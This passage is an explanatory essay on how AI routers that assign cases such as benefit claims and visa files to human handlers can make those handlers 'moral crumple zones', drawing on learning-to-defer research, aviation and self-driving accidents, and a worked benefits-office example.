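# Moral crumple zones when an AI decides which human handles a case

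## How an AI system decides which person handles a case

Organisations that decide large numbers of cases, such as benefit claims, visa applications, medical scans or complaints about online posts, increasingly use software called a router to divide them between machines and people. The router lets a machine settle some cases and passes the rest to staff, often choosing which member of staff gets each case. The rule it follows is its allocation policy, which includes the thresholds, the limits on each person's workload, and the objective. The policy owner is whoever has the authority to set that rule, change it or switch it off.

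A deferral occurs when the router passes a case to a person instead of leaving it to a machine. The handler is the person who receives and decides the case. The handover is the moment when the case and any accompanying information pass to the handler.

Handlers do not choose their cases, when the cases arrive, or how much other work is waiting, but the handler's name is on the file when a decision turns out badly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in roughly this position a moral crumple zone. Whether the blame is fair depends a good deal on what the router computes, what data it uses, and who can change how it works.

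### Three decisions about one case

A case that passes through a router involves three decisions, which people tend to confuse. For a visa application, they are whether the applicant gets the visa, whether a machine or a person decides that, and, if a person does, which person.

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), separates tools that assess applications from tools that assign them to officers unusually clearly. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool for visitors' requests to extend their stay. It approves the eligibility part of the most routine requests and sends the others to an officer for a full review. The tool cannot refuse anyone. An officer still runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. Other tools identify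 the expertise each file needs and group it with similar files, which then go to officers with the right skills. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, lists available capacity as another basis for distributing files. It also stresses that all refusals come from trained officers "who remain accountable for outcomes".

Two competent officers can read the same file differently, and the choice of officer is then part of the reason the applicant got that answer. Canadian rules do not treat the choice that way. According to *Uses of technology across the department*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), a sorting tool on its own needs no algorithmic impact assessment (the government's questionnaire for gauging the risks of automated decisions), because it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. The department says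 sorting matches files to officers "without influencing their decisions", which is right in the narrow sense that the sorting tools recommend nothing. Officers alone wrote the rules for sorting study permits, while the tool for overseas visitor visas also uses patterns that machine learning found in data. The department keeps the rules internal, partly to prevent fraud.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs does something similar on a much larger scale. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining Shortcomings with VA's National Work Queue Veterans Benefits Claims Management System* (2026), the printed record of a June 2024 hearing, includes explanations of the queue from officials and a union representative. Every day the queue recalls and redistributes more than 130,000 claims. It sends them to regional offices according to each office's capacity, and the offices pass them to teams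 and then to individuals. In 2024 the rules were pre-programmed rather than learned from data, so the routing was automated but hardly AI. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told the committee that the department is now expanding what the queue can do, in testimony covered by GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). When lawmakers raised the possibility of an automated system denying claims, Devlin answered, "Our people are making the decisions." Her answer addresses the outcome of a claim, but not who assigned it to whom or by what rule.

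Some AI systems make only part of the decision about who handles a case. New Zealand's accident compensation body has a model that chooses cases but not the staff who handle them. It searches medical notes and transcripts for claimants whose weekly payments the staff might suspend, and staff had reviewed 2,117 of its picks since June, according to *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026). In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites as a precedent, software chose how many radiologists read each scan, with one for low or intermediate risk and two for high risk. As of 2022, when Meta last updated *How technology helps prioritize review*, its automation did choose among people, routing posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Meta's *Transforming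 content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes plans for AI systems to take on more of the enforcement while people keep the most complex, high-impact decisions.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study routers under the name *learning to defer*. In an older approach, the machine hands over any case on which its confidence is too low. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) trace this approach back to work from 1970. But a case that is hard for the machine may also be hard for the person, and then deferring uses up the person's time without improving the decision. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely the person is to get the case right.

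*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a simple rule for one machine and one person, which is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. If the machine's best answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and the person has a 65 percent chance, the machine keeps the case despite the uncertainty. If the chances are 95 and 97 percent, the case goes to the person, even though the machine's answer is very likely to be right.

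A real office has a team, and the errors differ in cost. Alves and colleagues built a router for that situation, with fraud analysts in mind. In outline, the recipe goes like this:

1. Take past cases with known right answers and train a model to estimate how likely each answer is for a new case. This gives the machine's own expected error.
2. From the same archive, train a second model to estimate how likely each member of the team is to be right on a case with these features.
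3. Weight the errors by cost, so that a missed fraud, say, counts for more than a false alarm.
4. Collect the cases for a set period, such as a day, list how many each person can take, and search for the set of assignments with the best expected result overall.

The second step needs a record of who decided each case and whether they were right. Earlier methods for teams assumed that every member had judged every training case, which almost never happens. Alves and colleagues need only one person's judgement per case, but even that is hard for a benefits office to provide. A wrongful denial is usually discovered only if the claimant appeals or someone audits the file, so the office's records will show some handlers as right when they were wrong.

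The last step keeps the best analyst from getting every case. It also means that who gets a given case depends on what else came in that day.

There is another way to handle capacity, which is easier to write down. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, consider a pool of people and machines in which each must take a fixed share of the cases over the long run. They prove that the most accurate policy sends each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy on it after subtracting a constant, the "shadow price" of that person's capacity. Nobody picks the price by hand; it is the number that makes the shares come out right. In costs instead of accuracy, and with two kinds of error, the rule for a benefits claim $x$ becomes

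$$\text{route}(x) = \arg\min_{j}\,\big[\,c_D\, d_j(x) + c_A\, a_j(x) + \lambda_j\,\big]$$

Here $j$ stands for an option, either the machine or one of the caseworkers. The router estimates the chance $d_j(x)$ that option $j$ wrongly denies the claim and the chance $a_j(x)$ that it wrongly awards it. Those errors cost $c_D$ and $c_A$ respectively, and $\lambda_j$ is the price of $j$'s time. The router computes the sum in brackets for every option and sends the claim to the option with the lowest sum.

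When Wu and colleagues don't know in advance how much to penalize sending a person another case, they approximate the penalty with a running tally. The tally rises when that person has received more than their share of cases and gradually falls otherwise. Where reviewers are scarce, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly varies the penalty for deferring a case according to the state of the system.

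Wu and colleagues found that even when one worker is better than another at every kind of case, the best policy still sends many cases to the weaker worker and reserves the stronger one for cases where the gap between them is widest. This is important for questions of blame because a router working as intended can send a case to the worker it rates as more likely to get it wrong.

Alves and colleagues tested their router on fraud alerts from a dataset of a million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones. Nine simulated analysts and one machine shared the alerts in six scenarios, which varied the costs of errors and the volume of alerts. The router lowered the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average compared with rival methods. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057, the cost per hundred alerts was 4.58 for the machine alone,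 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for the router. But in the two scenarios where false alarms cost least relative to missed frauds, the model of the analysts' reliability ranked their chances of being right worse than a coin toss, and in one of those the router did no better than random assignment.

The analysts were also simulated, so they never got tired or minded which cases they received. Most routers are built on the same assumption about real people. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent early in the morning to 71.70 percent late in the morning. Routing also changes each person's case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases they receive, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) suggests this may alter their accuracy. Alves and colleagues warn that a router could send a highly skilled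 analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's record look worse than a colleague's.

### A claim at the benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year. A software vendor built its router and trained the models on the office's old files. The agency that runs the office is the policy owner and set the thresholds, the weight given to each of the two errors, and the workload limits. A team manager draws up the rota, answers for the team's output, and can move a claim by hand but cannot change the settings. Two of the caseworkers are X and Y. Like the Canadian tool, the system may approve claims but not deny them.

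A claim comes in from a man with a back injury and an irregular work history. The agency has set the cost of a wrongful denial at 10 and of a wrongful award at 4. The router estimates a 40 percent chance that the man is not eligible, which makes an automatic award risky, and produces these figures:

| Option | Chance of wrongful denial | Chance of wrongful award | Expected cost of error | Price of capacity | Total |
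|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine awards the claim | 0 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Caseworker X | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Caseworker Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Y should get the claim on expected error alone. But the price of Y's time is high, because Y is good at difficult medical claims and there are many of them. Y's advantage over X on this claim is worth 0.3 and the price of Y's time is 0.4 higher, so the claim goes to X. It would have gone to Y in a quieter week, with the price of Y's time below 0.5, or if the agency had set the cost of a wrongful denial at 15 and the prices had stayed the same.

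X reads the file, takes a gap in the man's employment record to mean that he left work by choice, and denies the claim. He was in fact eligible. X's position at that moment was this:

- X could see the claim form, the medical and employment papers, the agency's guidance, and the other claims waiting.
- X could not see the 40 percent estimate, the reason for the deferral, the comparison with Y, or how often earlier denials of similar claims had turned out to be wrong.
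- X could change the outcome of this claim. X could also ask the man for more evidence, spend longer on the file at the expense of the next one, or ask the manager to move it.
- X could not change which claims arrived, how many, or when, and had no say over the thresholds, the costs or the capacity limits.

This example is invented, but it is close to reality. At the hearing on the veterans' queue, the union official James Swartz testified that claims processors know what day a claim reached them but not how long they have before it goes back to the queue. Representative Chris Pappas said that processors rarely hear about their errors. Swartz also quoted a 2018 inspector general's report, which found that many staff who received claims about military sexual trauma lacked the experience or expertise to handle them. The department has since gone back to using specialised centres for these claims.

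### Four ways of being responsible

Is X responsible for the denial? The word covers at least four things, and the answer can differ for each.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. Someone has it if their conduct made a difference to what happened. X plainly has it, and so does the agency, since different costs would have sent the claim to Y, who might have caught the mistake. The vendor and whoever filled Y's week with other work have it too.

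Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and is at fault for it. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe an explanation. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and the law only sometimes requires fault for it. The agency might owe the man his back payments even if nobody there deserves blame.

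When Canadian officials write that officers remain accountable for outcomes, they could mean several things. An officer can explain why a file led to a refusal but usually can't explain why that file was assigned to them, and it would be strange to demand that they do.

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The first is control, meaning that the person could understand the situation and change its outcome in a predictable way. The second is knowledge, meaning that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Ignorance is therefore an excuse only when it isn't itself a failing. X cannot plead ignorance if the medical papers explained the gap in the man's employment and X skipped them, but probably can if the explanation was in an older file that never came with the handover. Both conditions come in degrees. Someone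 with forty claims to clear by five o'clock has some control over how carefully to read each one, but less than someone with ten.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count an AI system delegating to a human as one of three kinds of delegation, and treat the software that assigns jobs in ride-hailing and logistics as a present-day example. They argue that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as dividing up tasks. At the benefits office, responsibility and authority did not match. X had the duty to decide the claim and the authority to decide it either way, but no authority over the allocation policy that shaped the conditions of the decision. The agency controlled the settings that sent the claim to X. It knew nothing about this particular man, but it could have asked the vendor how many claims like his would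 probably go wrong.

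## What a moral crumple zone is, and when routing creates one

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to highly automated systems, where a person can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

Elish says a moral crumple zone exists when people wrongly attribute responsibility for a failure to someone who had only limited control over an automated system's behavior. This protects the technology's reputation by making the person nearest to it seem at fault, and Elish says it can happen by accident or by design. She studies public perceptions of blame, mostly through American news coverage, rather than legal liability, though she thinks press accounts and official inquiries carry those perceptions into decisions about liability.

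The people in Elish's cases have "limited" control. They have more than a bystander, who has none, but less than someone with full control, who deserves the blame they get.

### Two accidents and who got the blame

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a blocked pipe and accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as it should. A relief valve then opened, jammed, and let cooling water drain away. The backup supply was useless because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators couldn't read the reactor's water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than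 a third of the uranium core melted.

The operators made a serious mistake by switching off the pumps, but they did not control the instruments, the maintenance routine, or the managers' decision to keep the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story on the regulator's findings mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. As Elish points out, "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error, not the designer's.

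Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot, which can't work without that reading, handed control to the pilots. The handover also removed the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The other pushed forward, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Once the nose was steep enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the reading valid again and restarted the warning. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

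These pilots had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. They had authority over the aircraft and, as Elish concedes, enough information and time to save it. But the junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching an Airbus fly itself. Airbus also knew that the tubes on this model iced up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. French investigators listed cockpit feedback and training alongside the crew's mistakes, while American news reports led with the pilots. CNN didn't mention the known fault in the tubes until the second half of its story.

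Elish traces part of this to two American rules. One makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. The other considers an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 worked, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447 and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The companies had blamed pilot error, but the court held that they could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing in the pitot tubes and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways'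 *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found imprudent errors but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported.

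The conviction, seventeen years after the crash, shows that a long inquiry can move blame off the operators, so a crumple zone need not be permanent. "Solely" may even be too strong, because a pilot kept pulling up the nose of a stalled plane.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge Vasquez.

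*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) sets out what the car, the company and the driver each controlled. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, braking could no longer prevent one, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. The previous autumn, it had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. In a simulation Uber ran after the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

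Vasquez controlled where she looked. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the drop in attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works.

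The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors, although its job is to prevent accidents, not assign blame. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. Vasquez, the backup driver, was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers disputed the phone evidence, saying she was looking at a work messaging program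 on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyers argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

Public attention had shifted the same way much earlier. Headlines focused first on Uber and then, within days, on the driver, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019).

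Vasquez was partly a moral crumple zone. She could easily have kept her eyes on the road, and some of the blame was hers. But Uber, which had removed the second driver and disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, faced no charge. Someone can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Many handlers who make mistakes on routed cases will probably be in that position, and fewer will be wholly innocent.

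### Why the Therac-25 went the other way

Elish does not think every automated system produces a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine from the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave the dose again. A *New York Times* headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

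Elish infers from the contrast that timing and the operator's position affect whether a crumple zone forms. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, but the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first of them, when months of inquiries had already put the fault with the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were also the technicians' only way to know that anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island did know, but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the pilots had the information but were badly placed to act on it.

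Elish's last condition concerns whether the machine worked as intended. The Therac-25 did not, whereas she says the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed. That description is generous to Three Mile Island, where a valve jammed, but the general point is sound. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how components interact. They also give a less flattering account of the Therac-25, in which overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount the incidents, a delay that may have protected the technicians' reputations without helping the patients.

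At the benefits office, reporters don't rush to blame anyone for a wrongful denial, because it seldom makes the news and often nobody discovers it until an appeal. The name on the file takes the place of that coverage. The other two conditions fit better. X, the caseworker who wrongly denied the injured man's claim, knew only some of what mattered. The router was working as intended when it picked X, so it had no error to log, and a supervisor who later opens the file finds a bad decision but no system fault.

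The evidence for this is thin. Elish chose a few accidents that illustrate her idea and one that doesn't, and none of them involved a router. Case studies like these can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or whether people would have blamed the operator just as much after a handover from a human colleague. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, cites Elish's account of Flight 447 but points out that nobody had tested how potential jurors assign fault when harm follows a handover from machine to person. Avery ran experiments to test this.

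### Scapegoats, sponges and other neighbours

People usually load their own guilt onto a scapegoat on purpose, but a moral crumple zone doesn't need anyone to choose the victim. The job and its records determine who will take the blame before anything goes wrong. Suppose nobody at the agency has anything against X. After the appeal, the team manager looks up who signed the denial and sends X for retraining. If the router had sent the claim to the other caseworker, Y, and Y had made the same mistake, the manager would have sent Y instead.

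Elish also uses the phrase "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs responsibility. Someone an agency paid to sign every machine decision unread would be a liability sponge. The phrase describes what happens to the person, while "moral crumple zone" also describes what blaming that person protects, which in routing is the allocation policy.

The problem of many hands is an older idea than the moral crumple zone. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 with government officials in mind. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to pick out anyone who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, using the Therac-25 as an example. So many programmers and executives had a part in the machine that the responsibility of the key individuals became obscure. At the benefits office, the people who contribute range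 from the vendor to the manager who drew up the rota. Elish adds that when responsibility is blurred in this way, the operator may absorb it because everyone else's contribution is out of sight.

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions. Saying that someone is in a crumple zone, by contrast, normally implies that other people had control and escaped blame. Both ideas can still apply to the same case, because people faced with a gap may blame whoever is closest.

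### But the handler really did decide

One objection to using Elish's idea here is that X read the claim and denied it, rather than supervising a machine. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes trivial monitoring from endpoint actions. In trivial monitoring, a person can only stop the machine or let it finish. In an endpoint action, the machine does some of the work and then hands over to a person, whose answer becomes the output. A deferred claim is an endpoint action. X could have awarded the money or asked for more evidence, and no machine had recommended a denial.

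*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) sharpens the objection. According to the paper, the people who answer for an organisation's results must have both discretion and an aversion to punishment, while people in a moral crumple zone have only the aversion. X had discretion, so by that criterion X cannot be in a crumple zone.

If making the decision ruled out a crumple zone, neither of Elish's main cases would count as one. The pilots of Flight 447 were flying the plane when it stalled, and the operators at Three Mile Island switched off the pumps themselves. Their control was limited because other people had already settled the instruments, training and maintenance that shaped their choices. X's discretion is similarly limited, because X can decide what to do with this claim but not how many claims arrive or which documents come with them.

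The objection is right that time matters. The more chance X had to notice a problem and ask about it, the weaker the excuse. A caseworker may have an hour and a telephone, while the pilots had about four minutes in a falling aircraft.

Official statements can be true and still hide the limits of a handler's control. Canada's immigration department says that trained officers remain accountable for outcomes, much as the American aviation rule makes the pilot answerable for the flight. Both statements direct anyone seeking an explanation to the person who handled the case or flew the plane. If an office treats the router's job as done once an available caseworker has the claim, every later mistake counts as the caseworker's, just as the certification rule meant that only the pilots could have failed.

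A more useful test than asking only whether X made the decision is to ask whether a conscientious caseworker with the same training, papers and queue would probably have made the same mistake. If so, and if someone else could have prevented the mistake by changing something within their power, then blame that stops at X has created a crumple zone.

Chiodo and colleagues cite a checklist for effective human oversight of AI. The overseer needs to understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. These requirements are sensible, but they concern someone who oversees a machine, and a caseworker could understand the router perfectly while still missing a page of the claimant's file.

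### Four versions of the same mistake

The versions below all concern the claim from the man with the back injury and the gap in his employment record. In each one, X denies the claim, an appeal shows that the man was eligible, and the agency puts a mark on X's record but leaves the allocation policy unchanged.

Suppose first that X was careless. It was a quiet day with ten claims, the medical papers explained the gap, and X skipped them. A conscientious caseworker would have read them, so X deserves the mark and there is no crumple zone. The router's rating of Y as safer doesn't excuse X, because the two differed only as competent colleagues ordinarily do. If the agency knew that its staff often skipped medical papers and did nothing about it, then the agency and X are both at fault.

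Suppose X now has to clear forty claims in a seven-hour day, which leaves ten and a half minutes for each. If a file like this one takes half an hour to read properly, X can't read all forty properly, however conscientious X is. The agency set the workload limit, so blaming only X creates a crumple zone. The case for calling it one is weaker if X never asked to pass claims back and asking would have worked.

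The router can make overload look like a personal failing. Its estimate that X has an 8 percent chance of wrongly denying a claim comes from old files, and in the simple routing formula it doesn't rise as X's day fills up. When X then makes more mistakes than predicted, the caseworker seems to be at fault, even though the overload at the benefits office began with the agency's settings. The terms used to classify failures can add to this impression. Chiodo and colleagues list stress and overload among failures of "the human component", beside fatigue and cognitive bias, although they have a separate category for workflow problems such as unrealistic expectations.

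Careful people make mistakes on quiet days too, so showing that the workload was to blame takes a large batch of cases rather than a single denial. Suppose an audit found that conscientious caseworkers wrongly denied 8 percent of claims like this one when they handled ten a day, and 20 percent when they handled forty. About 12 of every 20 wrongful denials under the heavier load would not have happened under the lighter one. These figures are made up, but an agency could calculate the real ones if it audited enough files.

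In another version, X had plenty of time but lacked the right knowledge. The gap made sense only to someone who understood how this sort of injury comes and goes, which the agency had taught Y but not X. A conscientious person with X's training would have made the same mistake, so this is also a crumple zone. It would not be one if X had realised that the claim was too difficult and guessed anyway instead of sending it to an available colleague. The American veterans' department responded to a similar problem with its military sexual trauma claims by going back to specialised centres, which no individual claims processor could have done.

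Finally, suppose that the explanation for the gap was in an older file, which the handover left out, and that nothing in the papers hinted at it. Any careful caseworker would have denied the claim. Blaming X is the clearest misattribution of the four, but how long it lasts depends on why the file was missing. If the software should have attached it and didn't, the case resembles the Therac-25, because there is a bug to find and blame may move to the vendor once somebody looks. If the agency had decided that handovers would include only the last two years of papers, the software worked as designed and its logs will show no error. That version is closer to Elish's main cases, and the blame is more likely to stay with X. But if the claim form had mentioned an earlier application and X had never asked for it, some of the fault would be X's.

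To apply the test to a real denial, someone needs to know how long the queue was that day, what the router estimated for X and for Y, and what the handover left out. X could see the queue but not the estimates or the missing file. The agency and its vendor can get this information much more easily, so a caseworker in a crumple zone often won't be able to prove it without their help.

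## How the routing policy changes the errors people make

A manager judging a caseworker will probably look at the caseworker's error rate over a year, not at one file. A router can affect that rate by changing how many mistakes the caseworker makes, but it can also make the caseworker look better or worse when the way they work hasn't changed. Both can happen in the same year, and the manager can't tell from the error rate alone which did.

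### A year at the benefits office

Suppose that of the office's 10,000 claims a year, 8,000 are simple, 1,000 are moderately hard and 1,000 are very hard. Every caseworker gets 2 percent of simple claims wrong. X and Y each handle 1,000 of the 2,000 hard claims. These figures are new, and X is now more accurate than Y. X gets 5 percent of moderately hard claims and 15 percent of very hard ones wrong, while Y gets 10 percent and 30 percent wrong.

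At first people decide every claim, and X and Y each take half of each kind of hard claim. The caseworkers make 160 mistakes on simple claims. On hard claims X makes 100 mistakes and Y makes 200, so the office makes 460 in all.

The agency then gives the simple claims to a machine that gets 1 percent of them wrong. This cuts the total number of errors by 80, to 380. The caseworkers' error rate rises from 4.6 percent to 15 percent, even though nobody is doing worse work, because they no longer handle the easy claims. A newspaper could truthfully report that the caseworkers' error rate more than tripled after the office brought in AI.

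Next, the router sends all the very hard claims to X and the rest to Y. The total falls again, to 330. X's error rate is now 15 percent and Y's is 10 percent, although X is better than Y at both kinds of claim.

Finally, suppose the very hard claims reach X one after another, and this raises X's error rate on them from 15 to 21 percent. X then makes 210 mistakes instead of 150, and the total rises to 390.

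| Arrangement | Errors on simple claims | X's errors on 1,000 hard claims | Y's errors on 1,000 hard claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 160 | 100 | 200 | 460 |
| Machine takes the simple claims | 80 | 100 | 200 | 380 |
| Very hard claims go to X | 80 | 150 | 100 | 330 |
| They go to X in an unbroken run | 80 | 210 | 100 | 390 |

The last arrangement is worse than splitting the hard claims evenly, assuming that an even split wears nobody out. The two would do equally well if X's error rate were 20 percent. The agency might not notice when X passed that rate, because a router trained on files from when X had a mixed caseload would keep predicting 330.

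Sending the very hard claims to X does keep total errors down, since the opposite assignment would produce 430. X's advantage over Y is 15 points on very hard claims and only 5 on the others, so X prevents more errors by handling the very hard ones. Real workers can differ in the same way. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) looked at people labelling data for a search engine and found that the gap between good and bad workers was much wider on hard tasks than on easy ones. A router that uses such a gap to assign cases will tend to make its best workers' records look the worst.

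The machine's errors are also harder to see. It can approve claims but not deny them, so all 80 of its mistakes are wrongful awards, and someone who gets money by mistake is unlikely to appeal. Some of X's and Y's mistakes are wrongful denials, which people do appeal. Human errors will therefore make up an even larger majority of the errors discovered than the table suggests.

Breast screening provides some evidence that this kind of triage can reduce errors overall. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies in which software decided which scans needed human readers, or how many. Cancer detection stayed about the same, while recalls, in which women are called back for more tests, fell by 11 percent, which means there were fewer false alarms. Detection held steady partly because each study had set its threshold to keep it steady.

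*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies and found no clear change in recalls, though they fell by a fifth in a Danish programme and rose by 13 percent in a Spanish one. The review attributes such differences to where the operator sets the triage threshold and how the programme settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. It gives the same explanation for differences in how much reading work AI saves, which ranged from about 38 to 63 percent. These settings are part of the allocation policy, so the same software can produce quite different errors under different policy owners.

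There is less evidence about how the work left to people changes. ICMI, which publishes for the call-centre trade, says that once AI has taken the easy calls, the remaining calls are harder and take longer on average. That fits the second row of the table, but it's an industry observation rather than a controlled comparison.

### Harder cases or worse work

X's error rate is an average of X's rates on each kind of claim, weighted by how much of each kind X receives. If $s_k$ is the share of X's claims that are of kind $k$, and $r_k$ is X's error rate on that kind, then

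$$E = \sum_k s_k\, r_k$$

The router sets the shares. When the allocation policy changes, the shares may go from $s_k$ to $s'_k$ and the error rates from $r_k$ to $r'_k$, and the change in X's overall rate splits into two parts:

$$E' - E = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\, r_k \;+\; \sum_k s'_k\,(r'_k - r_k)$$

The first sum, the case-mix effect, is how much X's rate would have changed if X had performed as before on every kind of claim. The second sum is the change in how X performs on claims of the same kind.

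X's error rate rises from 10 percent under the even split to 21 percent under the unbroken run. Five of those 11 points come from the change in case mix, since very hard claims go from half of X's work to all of it. This part of the increase isn't evidence that X got worse, and it didn't harm claimants, because someone had to decide those claims and Y would have got more of them wrong. The other 6 points represent 60 people who received the wrong decision because of the schedule.

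The case-mix effect also explains how X can beat Y on both kinds of claim and still have the worse overall rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951.

The same arithmetic applies to machines' scores. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, shows that a combined score can change with the share of cases sent down each route, even if nothing changes within any route. In one of its comparisons, 67 percent of a model's positive labels were right on a sample weighted towards hard items, while 96 percent of the same model's positive labels were right on a representative sample.

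Hospitals have this problem without a router. In *Improving quality of stroke care through benchmarking center performance*, centres that treated more severe strokes tended to have relatively good results, but the differences between centres became visible only after adjustment for how ill the patients were. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* notes that doctors who take complex cases should be expected to have more complications, and cites a survey in which heart and chest surgeons worried that patients would misread published results. X is in much the same position as a surgeon who gets the difficult referrals. Colleagues usually know which surgeon that is, but a caseworker may not know that the router is sending them the difficult cases.

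One possible remedy is to adjust for case mix, but that depends on having the right labels. *Statistical profiling of hospital performance using acute coronary syndrome mortality* warns that poor adjustment can unfairly target hospitals that admit high-risk patients, and that the risk model itself may be wrong. At the benefits office, the vendor's model would probably assign the label "very hard". If it wrongly labels some of X's very hard claims as moderately hard, X will seem to have become bad at moderately hard claims.

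The error count is uncertain too. In the US disability benefits system, one sign of a bad decision is that a reviewer sends it back. But reviewers differ, as *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) points out, so how often decisions come back depends partly on who reviews them.

### When most of the deferred cases have the same answer

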